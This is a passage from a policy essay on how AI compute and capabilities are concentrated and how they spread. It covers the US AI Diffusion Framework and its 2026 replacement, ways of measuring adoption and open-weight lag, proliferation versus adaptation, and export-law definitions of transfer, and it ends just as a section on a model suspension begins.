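The complaint about access is that people or countries with a good claim to take part in AI development can't get enough compute to do so. Low concentration among sellers would not necessarily solve this problem, because a university might be unable to pay for compute even if fifty companies competed to rent out chips at cost.

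*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) rejects a general right to unlimited compute. It proposes that universities and public-interest researchers have enough compute if they can check companies' claims, identify risks and develop alternatives without relying on the companies they are evaluating. One could apply this test by taking the main safety claims that developers published in a year and counting how many an outside group could afford to check.

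Governments have responded with public computing pools, such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*). Companies also donate cloud credits, but Marciniak warns that these can steer researchers towards topics that suit the donor's platform. Sastry and colleagues doubt that reserving chips for delivery to poorer countries would usually be the best approach for now, because large data centres also need specialists, a strong electricity supply and water. They suggest that reserving subsidised capacity in existing data centres might help sooner. However, renting machines abroad would leave those countries dependent on a foreign state.

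### Political power

Some critics object that a few companies make decisions with large public effects and don't have to answer for them. Marciniak calls this private governance and considers the risk greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Suppose a cloud company suspends a hospital network's account. If the hospitals can move to another provider within a day, or an independent body can quickly restore the account, the company has much less power over them than its size suggests.

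Electricity is another example. Marciniak describes how Ireland's regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres to the grid after their demand grew rapidly. A few very large customers can influence what a grid operator builds while keeping the option of moving to another country, which households can't easily do.

Marciniak's study is a narrative review of how such harms could arise, so it doesn't show how often the four conditions occur together. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute providers didn't seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes, but might in future. Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in how governments regulate compute. The remedies for this complaint are transparency, independent review and the ability to switch provider. Nationalising the data centres wouldn't be enough, since a government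 can also make opaque decisions that nobody can appeal.

### The case for few suppliers

A concentrated supply chain can help a government control dangerous uses of AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed. A few companies also dominate several stages of production. A government that wanted a register of every advanced AI chip could start with TSMC, which makes the large majority of them. It would have to find and inspect far more sites if production were spread across two hundred factories.

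Sastry and colleagues think that control over compute could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards beneficial projects and enforce rules. They also warn that it could entrench authoritarian governments and would not address some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the total for models like GPT-4. A specialised model trained with that little compute could be dangerous without needing a large cluster. The case for this control is therefore strongest for risks from the largest general models.

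The argument relies mainly on concentration among chipmakers. If all the chips came from one factory, a government could still trace them even if a thousand companies owned them. Governability therefore conflicts little with more competition in the cloud, but it conflicts directly with national independence, because the few governments that can use the supply chain to enforce safety rules can also use it against a rival or to pressure an ally.

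Spreading compute more widely can therefore serve one aim while defeating another.

| Measure | What it could improve | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Split a US cloud company into five competing US companies | Prices and choice for customers | Oversight, since regulators must deal with more companies |
| Move US-owned chips to data centres in poorer countries | Access, if local users get some of the capacity | Security, since there are more sites to protect from theft |
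| Build a domestic chip industry | Independence from foreign governments | Foreign governments' ability to enforce safety rules |
| Require several parties to approve each large training run | Protection against one reckless developer | Accountability, since each party gains a veto |

Spreading compute across many states has uncertain effects on oversight. Sastry and colleagues note that those states could find it harder to coordinate on responsible use. They also cite an argument that wider access in poorer countries would make AI development there more visible and so help international coordination. The effect probably depends on whether the operators of the new data centres report to anyone.

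### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on where advanced compute could be held. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Part of the concern is that the United States could become dependent on other countries.

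The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Exceptions depended on the destination, and commentators described three tiers of destinations. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members. Companies from these places could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, remained under the existing strict controls. Most countries were in the middle tier and faced limits on quantity.

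The rule stated these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, based on a conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The main limits for the middle tier were as follows:

| What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
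|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| One country, for chips under ordinary licences | 790 million in total for 2025 to 2027 | 49,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 99,000 |
| One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 317,000 |

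Chips belonging to approved companies didn't count towards the country limit, and several such companies could operate in the same country, so a country's total compute could exceed the limit. To be approved, a company from a middle-tier country had to meet detailed security standards, and its government needed an arrangement with the United States. Officials set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size they expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

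Companies from top-tier countries could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. Approved companies could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI compute outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

An approved US company with chips equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 outside the top tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place all 250,000. Once it reached the limit in one of them, it would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for every further chip it placed there. A company a tenth of the size could have placed only 7,000 chips in the same country.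 A government that wanted a large cluster quickly would therefore have had a reason to choose one of the biggest cloud companies, which could have given those companies more market power.

These percentages applied to chips that a company owned. The state's investment fund owns the chips in the earlier Gulf example, so they wouldn't have counted towards the American operator's 7 per cent. They would have counted towards the fund's allowance if it had approval, and otherwise towards the country's limit. If the fund sought approval, the operator would have needed it too. The French laboratory would have faced a further restriction, because an approved data centre outside the top tier couldn't be used to train the most advanced closed models without permission, even for a French customer.

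The rule's supporters could argue that it reduced the risk of smuggling and theft. According to its preamble, middle-tier countries could also still develop any model "short of the frontier", and the rule placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet. Neither point addressed the problem of dependence. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule signalled to 120 countries that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. The European Commission objected to second-tier status for close partners. Nvidia and AMD, which both had sales at stake, argued that the restrictions could push buyers towards China.

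### Withdrawal and replacement

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Bureau told its staff not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The repeal took 18 months. An unofficial copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still required US companies to keep half their compute in the United States.

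In the meantime, the administration planned to negotiate with countries one by one. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar those countries spent at home. A draft rule from early 2026, which the Commerce Department withdrew, would also have required operators of foreign clusters with at least 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to invest in the United States. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened policy towards China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions.

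A new rule finally repealed the Framework on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the approval scheme for data centres and the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The country allocations and the 25, 7 and 50 per cent limits are therefore gone. Older rules had still required licences for about 40 countries, and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) cites the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China and other restricted countries. *Controls In The Cloud* also describes a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities.

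The new rule also covers rented compute. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that this requirement can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. At the Gulf data centre, the French laboratory wouldn't trigger this control, but a Chinese company that rented a thousand H100s there would. The control depends on who rents the chips, whereas the 2025 limits depended mainly on where the chips were and who owned them.

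The rule may be revised or withdrawn. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access", and that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought its existing authority was not enough.

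### Without the word "concentration"

If the start-up, the minister, the researcher and the citizen could not use the words "concentration", "dominance" or "monopoly", they could still agree with the company about how many chips it owns and where they are.

The start-up and the company would disagree about whether another seller could offer the same service at a lower price within a few years. Data on prices, margins and past attempts to enter the market would help answer this. The start-up might still want to use the word "concentrated", because calling a market "highly concentrated" has consequences under US merger guidelines.

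The minister and US officials would disagree about whether the United States would ever cut off a friendly country, and how quickly that country could replace the chips. The minister could point out that the US government announced limits on most of the world in 2025, abandoned them within months, and introduced different ones in 2026. The officials could reply that the government never enforced the first limits and aimed the second mainly at China.

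The researcher's dispute is partly technical, because engineers can estimate how much compute it takes to check a developer's claims. But better estimates won't settle whether taxpayers or the developer should pay for that compute, which is a question about fairness.

The citizen wants to know who could make the company explain or reverse a decision. Someone who favours a few closely supervised suppliers might answer that the government could. The citizen would then ask who could make the government do the same, and whether people in other countries would have any say.

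## Capability diffusion: adoption, the ability to build, and proliferation

The US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 limited where companies could send chips. Ten months later, Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced a report on how many people use AI tools. Both used the term "AI diffusion", but a country could have widespread use of AI tools even if the framework limited its access to chips.

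People use "diffusion" in at least three senses. It can mean adoption, the use of AI by more people and firms, or the spread of the ability to build or run capable models. The third sense, proliferation, is usually that same spread of ability described as a threat.

A country's rate of AI use often doesn't match its ability to build AI models. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of use in the world, at 70.1 per cent of working-age people in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion* lists the seven countries that Microsoft credited with frontier-level models, and the Emirates isn't one of them. The United States leads in building models but ranked only 21st in use. China is second on the list of model builders, less than six months behind the United States, yet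 Microsoft puts its rate of use at 16.4 per cent, below the world average of 17.8.

### Adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting technologies matters more to national power than inventing them. On his account, the countries that gained most from technologies such as machine tools and computers were those that spread them through many industries. This requires many ordinary engineers who can apply the technology, and a few brilliant laboratories cannot replace them.

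Microsoft measures something simpler. It defines AI diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Nobody counts these people directly. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimate the share from data that Windows computers send to Microsoft:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor.

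Suppose 40 per cent of the Microsoft users in a country visit AI sites and the device factor is 0.5. The desktop share is then 20 per cent. If mobile internet traffic equals desktop traffic, the method assumes that 20 per cent of people use AI on a phone. It also assumes the two habits are independent, so 4 per cent of people do both, and the final figure is 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 per cent. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the correct figure would be 20 per cent. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger and expect a slight overestimate as a result.

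The device factor gives a country's position on a scale. The country with the fewest computers and tablets per working-age person gets 0.1, a country at the 90th percentile gets 1, and the rest fall in between. A country at 0.5 therefore need not have devices for exactly half its people.

Another adjustment affects countries where few users agree to share data, as in parts of Europe. If a country's rate of agreement is half the global average, the method gives equal weight to the country's own figure and the world figure. A country with a raw share of 50 per cent would be adjusted to 35 per cent if the world average were 20 per cent. This protects against noisy data but pulls unusual countries towards the world average.

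The method excludes anyone who uses their computer for less than 90 minutes a month, though this minimum seems to apply to computer use rather than AI use. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports that a single visit to any of 19 AI tools makes someone a user. It also reports that official Chinese figures for adoption in China are much higher than Microsoft's. Misra and colleagues warn that their data on China, Russia and Iran are limited.

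Microsoft's figures give a rough picture of where people use AI, but whether they show a widening gap between the Global North and the Global South depends on how the gap is measured. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that use rose to 28.8 per cent in the North and 16.2 per cent in the South in the second quarter of 2026. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78.

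A larger problem for Ding's purposes is that the measure ignores how much people use AI and what they use it for. A country would score 100 per cent if every adult asked a chatbot for one recipe a month, but might score only 10 per cent if a tenth of its adults were engineers who had rebuilt its factories around AI.

### How the ability to build spreads

The ability to build a given model can spread even if its developer keeps everything secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a model in which a developer turns money into operations, and operations into performance:

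p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Here i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ gives the number of operations that money buys, and fₐ gives the performance p that those operations produce. Performance is measured directly, for example by how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as fixing a program, and it may appear suddenly as performance rises.

AI hardware and algorithms both improve with time. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates imply that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices fell at a similar pace. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5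 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, which benefits the richest developers too.

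A numerical example shows the two together. It assumes that efficiency rises fourfold a year, or about tenfold every 20 months, and that nobody changes their budget. A model's score is the base-10 logarithm of the product of its training budget in dollars and the gain in efficiency since the start, and capability X appears at a score of 10. A model trained for $1 billion scores 9 at the start, and one trained for the same amount 20 months later scores 10.

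| Month | Cost of reaching X | Leader ($1 billion) | Second firm ($100 million) | University ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 20 | $1 billion | **10** | 9 | 7 |
| 40 | $100 million | 11 | **10** | 8 |
| 60 | $10 million | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 80 | $1 million | 13 | 12 | **10** |

By month 80 all three can build a model with capability X, but the leader is still one point ahead of the second firm and three ahead of the university, as it was at the start. AI has therefore spread if measured by the number of holders of X, but nothing has changed if measured by the gap between the best model and the rest.

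The delay between two actors in this example is

delay in years = log(ratio of their budgets) / log(yearly gain in efficiency).

For the leader and the second firm, this is log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. If efficiency rose eightfold a year, the delay would fall to about 1.1 years, but the gap would still be one point. A shorter delay therefore doesn't always mean the followers have become more equal.

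Real leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. If the leader in the example spent ten times as much from month 40, it would score 12 that month and lead by two points, but the extra spending would not change the day the second firm reaches X.

A ceiling on useful performance has the opposite effect. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth very little. If scores above 11 brought no further benefit, the leader would reach 11 in month 40, the second firm in month 60 and the university in month 100, by which time the leader would have no advantage over either. Pilz and colleagues add that a small lead can still be worth a great deal where one side's gain is another's loss, as in high-speed trading.

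The model assumes that everyone benefits from new algorithms, and this has become less true. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If only the leader knew the better algorithms, X would get cheaper for the leader and barely cheaper for the university. The model also assumes that people can use only what they train. If the leader published its weights in month 20, the university could run X immediately, 60 months before it could have trained it, provided it had the machines.

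### How far behind are open models?

Because weights are one of the fastest routes, researchers often measure diffusion by how far open-weight models trail closed ones. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, states one version of the calculation. An open-weight model comes out on date D with a score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. The lag is

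D − T.

By this measure, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind closed models because its score of 51 on a composite index matched GPT-5.4's. The best closed model had a score of 60 by then. The lag measures how much earlier closed models reached GLM-5.2's score, but it doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60. If open developers published nothing for the next year, GLM-5.2's lag would still be 3.4 months.

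Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening.

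In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch's estimate of the lag is similar but not directly comparable, because it is an average over several months for the best open models from any country, on a mixture of abilities, while the Institute's covers two particular models and one ability. A model trained mainly on mathematics could be two months behind on a general index and ten months behind at breaking into computers.

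Epoch's own work shows how much the choice of task matters. On its test of whether models can follow photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed closed models by about seven months. To find out whether open-weight models lag further behind in cyber than in general ability, researchers would have to run the same open and closed models through both sets of tests.

The tests may misstate the gap. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it, with private tests showing a gap almost twice as large. One explanation is that developers can train towards questions they have seen. Applying the full correction to Epoch's figure would raise it from four months to nearly eight, though any index that already includes private tests would need a smaller correction. Tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies,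 whose versions may perform worse than the original.

The cyber figure is more relevant to policy on dangerous capabilities, since a hacker gains little from a model's general knowledge. But neither figure measures how many people could use such a model. A large open-weight model needs expensive machines to run, so a criminal with a laptop may be much further behind than the model is.

### A good to share or a risk to limit

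Governments at the UN mostly treat the spread of AI as something to encourage. In March 2024, the General Assembly resolved to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" in a resolution proposed by the United States. In July, it adopted another, proposed by China, on "capacity-building of artificial intelligence". Both passed without a vote. The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 used stronger wording in its voluntary "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI".

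Non-proliferation proposals start by identifying who shouldn't have a capability. Some strategists want even rival states to cooperate to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists. Pilz and colleagues use both "diffuse" and "proliferate" to describe the same mechanism, the access effect. They write that "capabilities diffuse over time" when discussing competition between firms, and that "dangerous capabilities proliferate over time" when discussing misuse.

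The term "proliferation" can also cover beneficial cases. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses it for a broad shift towards models that are small, hidden from regulators, easy to augment, trained on scattered machines or open-weight. He lists both benefits and dangers. For example, a small model on a phone can keep medical questions private and may be easier to audit. He also cites a forecast that the cost of a given capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years, which is equivalent to a fourfold fall each year.

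The term "proliferation" comes from arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, in which more states get weapons, from vertical proliferation, in which states that have them build more or better ones. The access effect resembles the first and the performance effect the second. A plan that stops new actors from reaching a given capability while the leader continues to advance addresses only horizontal proliferation. States without nuclear weapons have complained about that asymmetry for decades, and states without frontier laboratories could make the same complaint.

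Much of the conflict among delegates comes from the words "diffusion", "proliferation" and "capacity". A health minister who wants clinics to have translation software and an official who wants to keep pathogen design from terrorists have compatible goals. They disagree when one model can do both tasks and its developer proposes to publish the weights. The dispute is then about how many clinics would benefit, whether paid access would serve them equally well, and how much the weights would help an attacker.

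The nuclear comparison is also weak on enforcement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training the largest models, but copying weights takes no chips, and the access effect keeps reducing the number of chips an imitator needs. In the example, a government would have to watch everyone with $1 billion in month 20 and everyone with $1 million in month 80 to confine X to authorised developers.

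### Using the interval before a capability spreads

This growing burden of surveillance is a reason to look for an alternative to non-proliferation. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes that society use the interval before a capability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and her strategy "more realistic and less authoritarian". *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, describes the buffer as the time between a capability's first demonstration, usually at high cost, and its wide availability.

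She is arguing against an argument common among people who work on AI safety. It holds that AI will become good enough at coding and science to make massive attacks much easier, that enough people would carry them out, and that we must therefore keep such AI out of their hands. One can accept the first two claims and still reject the conclusion if defenders can make the attacks fail.

Pilz and colleagues described a similar "critical period" in 2023 and suggested how to use it. Leading developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments. Governments could then require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, or they could fund tools that use the best models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The performance effect helps defenders, because their models keep improving while attackers catch up to earlier ones.

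How much time defenders have depends on when they notice the danger:

usable interval = date the capability spreads − date someone recognises it.

If open-weight models follow after four months and the developer takes three to discover what its model can do, one month is left to respond. A software company might fix a serious flaw in a month, but a legislature couldn't pass a law on DNA screening. In the example's slower route, where each actor has to train its own model, the second firm follows after 20 months and the university after 60.

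Pilz and colleagues ask developers not to speed up the spread of advanced models, and in particular to give weights only to responsible researchers at first. Their proposal therefore depends partly on the restraint it was meant to replace. This delay in release requires much less of governments than permanent non-proliferation, because it has to last only until the defences are ready. But somebody still has to decide when they are ready, and a developer in another country may publish first.

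It also fails if no defence exists. A very capable protein model might be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict capabilities that favour the attacker so heavily. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. The dispute between Toner and the people she criticises is therefore mostly about particular dangers. For most software flaws, preparation looks more promising than control, since defenders can find and repair them with the same tools attackers use. The case for restriction is much stronger for engineered pathogens, because a vaccine may take longer than the interval to develop.

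### Three hard cases

If a company releases the weights of a strong coding model, anyone with suitable machines can run and alter it the same day. The ability to train a similar model hardly spreads, because the weights don't include the data, the chips or the engineers. Adoption may rise later, but Microsoft's measure could miss it, because people who run the model on their own computers don't visit the AI sites that Microsoft tracks. Whether the release counts as proliferation depends on what the model can do. If it can break into a power grid, someone who had praised the release as democratic diffusion would have reason to reconsider.

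A ministry that buys access to a foreign model has usually only adopted it. Its staff can use the model but can't inspect or keep it. National adoption statistics may not change if the staff already used chatbots at home. But if an intelligence ministry buys access to a model that is good at hacking, it gains a dangerous capability that it can't build. This isn't proliferation if the term means the spread of the ability to build or run a model. A government that cares about who can carry out an attack should still count this case, while noting that the supplier can monitor the ministry and cut it off, which it couldn't do if the weights were published.

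The third case is a laboratory that reads a published training method and reproduces it. No new person uses AI as a result, so adoption stays the same and a count of users would miss the change. Yet this is the deepest form of the second sense, because the laboratory can now train a successor without anyone's help. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries (2024)* comes closer by counting scientific papers that researchers write together, within and across borders, but that count would also miss a laboratory that works alone from a published paper. A non-proliferation policy would be hard to apply here too, because the method may have been published years earlier, before anyone knew what a model trained that way could do.

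## Transfer: what moves, to whom, and by what act

A transfer is a single act that a government can forbid or license, unlike diffusion, which is an outcome that researchers measure afterwards. In AI, four main things can move. Chips let the recipient train or run models. A model's weights let them run and alter that model. Know-how, such as a chip design or a training method, helps them build their own chips or models. Access to a running model lets them send it requests for as long as the provider allows, and keep the answers.

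A supplier can transfer a dangerous capability by shipping goods, allowing downloads, publishing information, showing it to a foreign colleague or renting out remote access to machines. Theft can also transfer a capability. If a rule covers only some of these acts, people have a reason to use the others. For example, a firm that can't buy chips may be able to rent them.

### The definitions in US law

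The US Export Administration Regulations define several of these acts in detail. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology". The underlying statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The first meaning of "export" is sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including by parcel or email. Boston College's *Key Definitions* also lists hand luggage, conversations, video sessions and downloads from the cloud.

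An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. The regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, treat "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. If a chip designer in California shows controlled plans to a French colleague, the law treats the plans as having gone to France. According to the bureau's *Deemed exports*, the rule doesn't apply to a colleague who has become a US citizen or permanent resident.

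The words "most recent" matter for people who have changed nationality. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under these regulations. Under the separate US regulations for weapons, as Boston College explains, the same disclosure counts as an export to every country where the engineer has ever held citizenship and to any country where they are now a permanent resident. It would therefore also be an export to Iran.

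The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* describes two kinds of release. One is "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code. The other is an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. A visitor who walks past a rack of AI chips learns nothing about their design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Bureau's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that "potential access" isn't one either.

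Two more terms apply after an item has left the United States. A reexport is the sending of the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses the item, or for what, within a single foreign country.

Sending the US designer's chips to the data centre in the Gulf is an export. If the state's investment fund later sells them to a company in India, that is a reexport, and if it sells them to another company in the same Gulf state, that is an in-country transfer. If a manager at the data centre gives an Indian engineer a controlled manual on the chips' design, the law normally treats this as a deemed reexport to India, even if the engineer never returns there.

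A transfer can fall under any of these labels without requiring a licence. Whether it requires one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For example, a tourist who flies abroad with a laptop has exported it, but usually doesn't need a licence.

### Objects and acts

The table applies the definitions to a supplier in the United States. A dash marks a combination that can't occur in practice.

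| Act | Chips | Model weights | Know-how | Access to a running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment abroad | Export | Export, for example on a drive | Export, for example in a manual | – |
| Download from abroad | – | Export | Export | – |
| Publication | – | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations | Disputed |
| Disclosure to a foreign national in the US | Deemed export only if it reveals technology | Deemed export | Deemed export | Disputed |
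| Remote rental | Traditionally not an export | Not an export if the provider keeps the weights | – | Disputed, but traditionally not an export |
| Theft | Export if the thief takes them abroad | Needs authorisation like an export | Needs authorisation like an export | Disputed |

The column for weights is based on the assumption that weights count as technology. The Harvard essay describes this as probable, and the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. The column for know-how covers only information that meets the statutory definition, which would exclude a general talk on managing a research team.

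A developer whose weights are subject to control may need a licence to give them to one French researcher in California, but the exception in the row for publication lets it post them online for the whole world without one. The exception protects free access to information, and a licence would achieve little once everyone had a copy. But publication spreads a model further than any other transfer, and the regulations leave that decision to the developer.

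Theft is an awkward case of transfer, because the owner doesn't give anything. The export regulations therefore place the duty on whoever causes the release. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, anyone who releases technology or software "to yourself or another person", for instance by using "access information", needs the same authorisation as an exporter. Someone who copies controlled weights with a stolen password therefore breaks export law as well as any law against hacking. This is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, so a government that fears theft has more to gain from requiring developers to protect their weights.

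### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework added model weights to the US list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover published weights, so a developer could exempt its model by publishing the weights.

The training run in the first section used 10,000 chips for 100 days and performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach the threshold in the same time, the developer would have needed about 29,000 such chips.

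A fixed threshold of this kind becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues reported that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. If language models improved at the same rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 by using 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in July 2026, and the entry wouldn't cover the newer model.

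The entry also didn't affect people who only used a model through a website, because they never received its weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Framework controlled weights, not models, and didn't address whether a model as a whole was technology.

In May 2025 the Bureau stopped enforcing the Framework and promised a formal repeal. Mayer Brown still described a policy of non-enforcement in June 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* dates the repeal of the control on weights to November 2026. Some accounts, including the Harvard essay, describe the Framework as rescinded in May 2025. The difference mattered little to developers, who had no reason to expect enforcement, but it meant that US regulations still contained an unused definition of controlled weights in June 2026.

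### Renting distant chips

Suppose a Chinese company can't get a licence to buy a thousand advanced chips, so it rents a thousand in Malaysia over the internet. It uploads its data and program, trains a model and downloads the weights. It has gained nearly everything it wanted from the chips without owning them.

The definitions fit this case badly. The chips were exported when they went to Malaysia, perhaps lawfully and years before the tenant arrived, and they don't move when the tenant logs in. The tenant also doesn't inspect anything that reveals how the chips work. The weights that go to China are new information that the tenant created, and the cloud company may never have seen them. An official could argue that a new tenant is a new user of the chips, which would make the rental an in-country transfer. The cloud company could reply that it is still the user and only sells a service.

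The Bureau long accepted something close to the second view. According to Mayer Brown, it issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, would authorise the Bureau to regulate remote access to items subject to the regulations. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that legislators thought the Bureau lacked this power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a legislature may also pass a bill to settle doubts about a power an agency already has.

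According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* in the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule that repealed the Framework still controls shipments of chips and changes in the use of chips already abroad, but whether the supplier needs permission depends on who the tenant is. The rule therefore doesn't have to treat a login as an export. However, the requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary whose ownership is hard to trace.

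### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The dispute over access extended to AI models themselves in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

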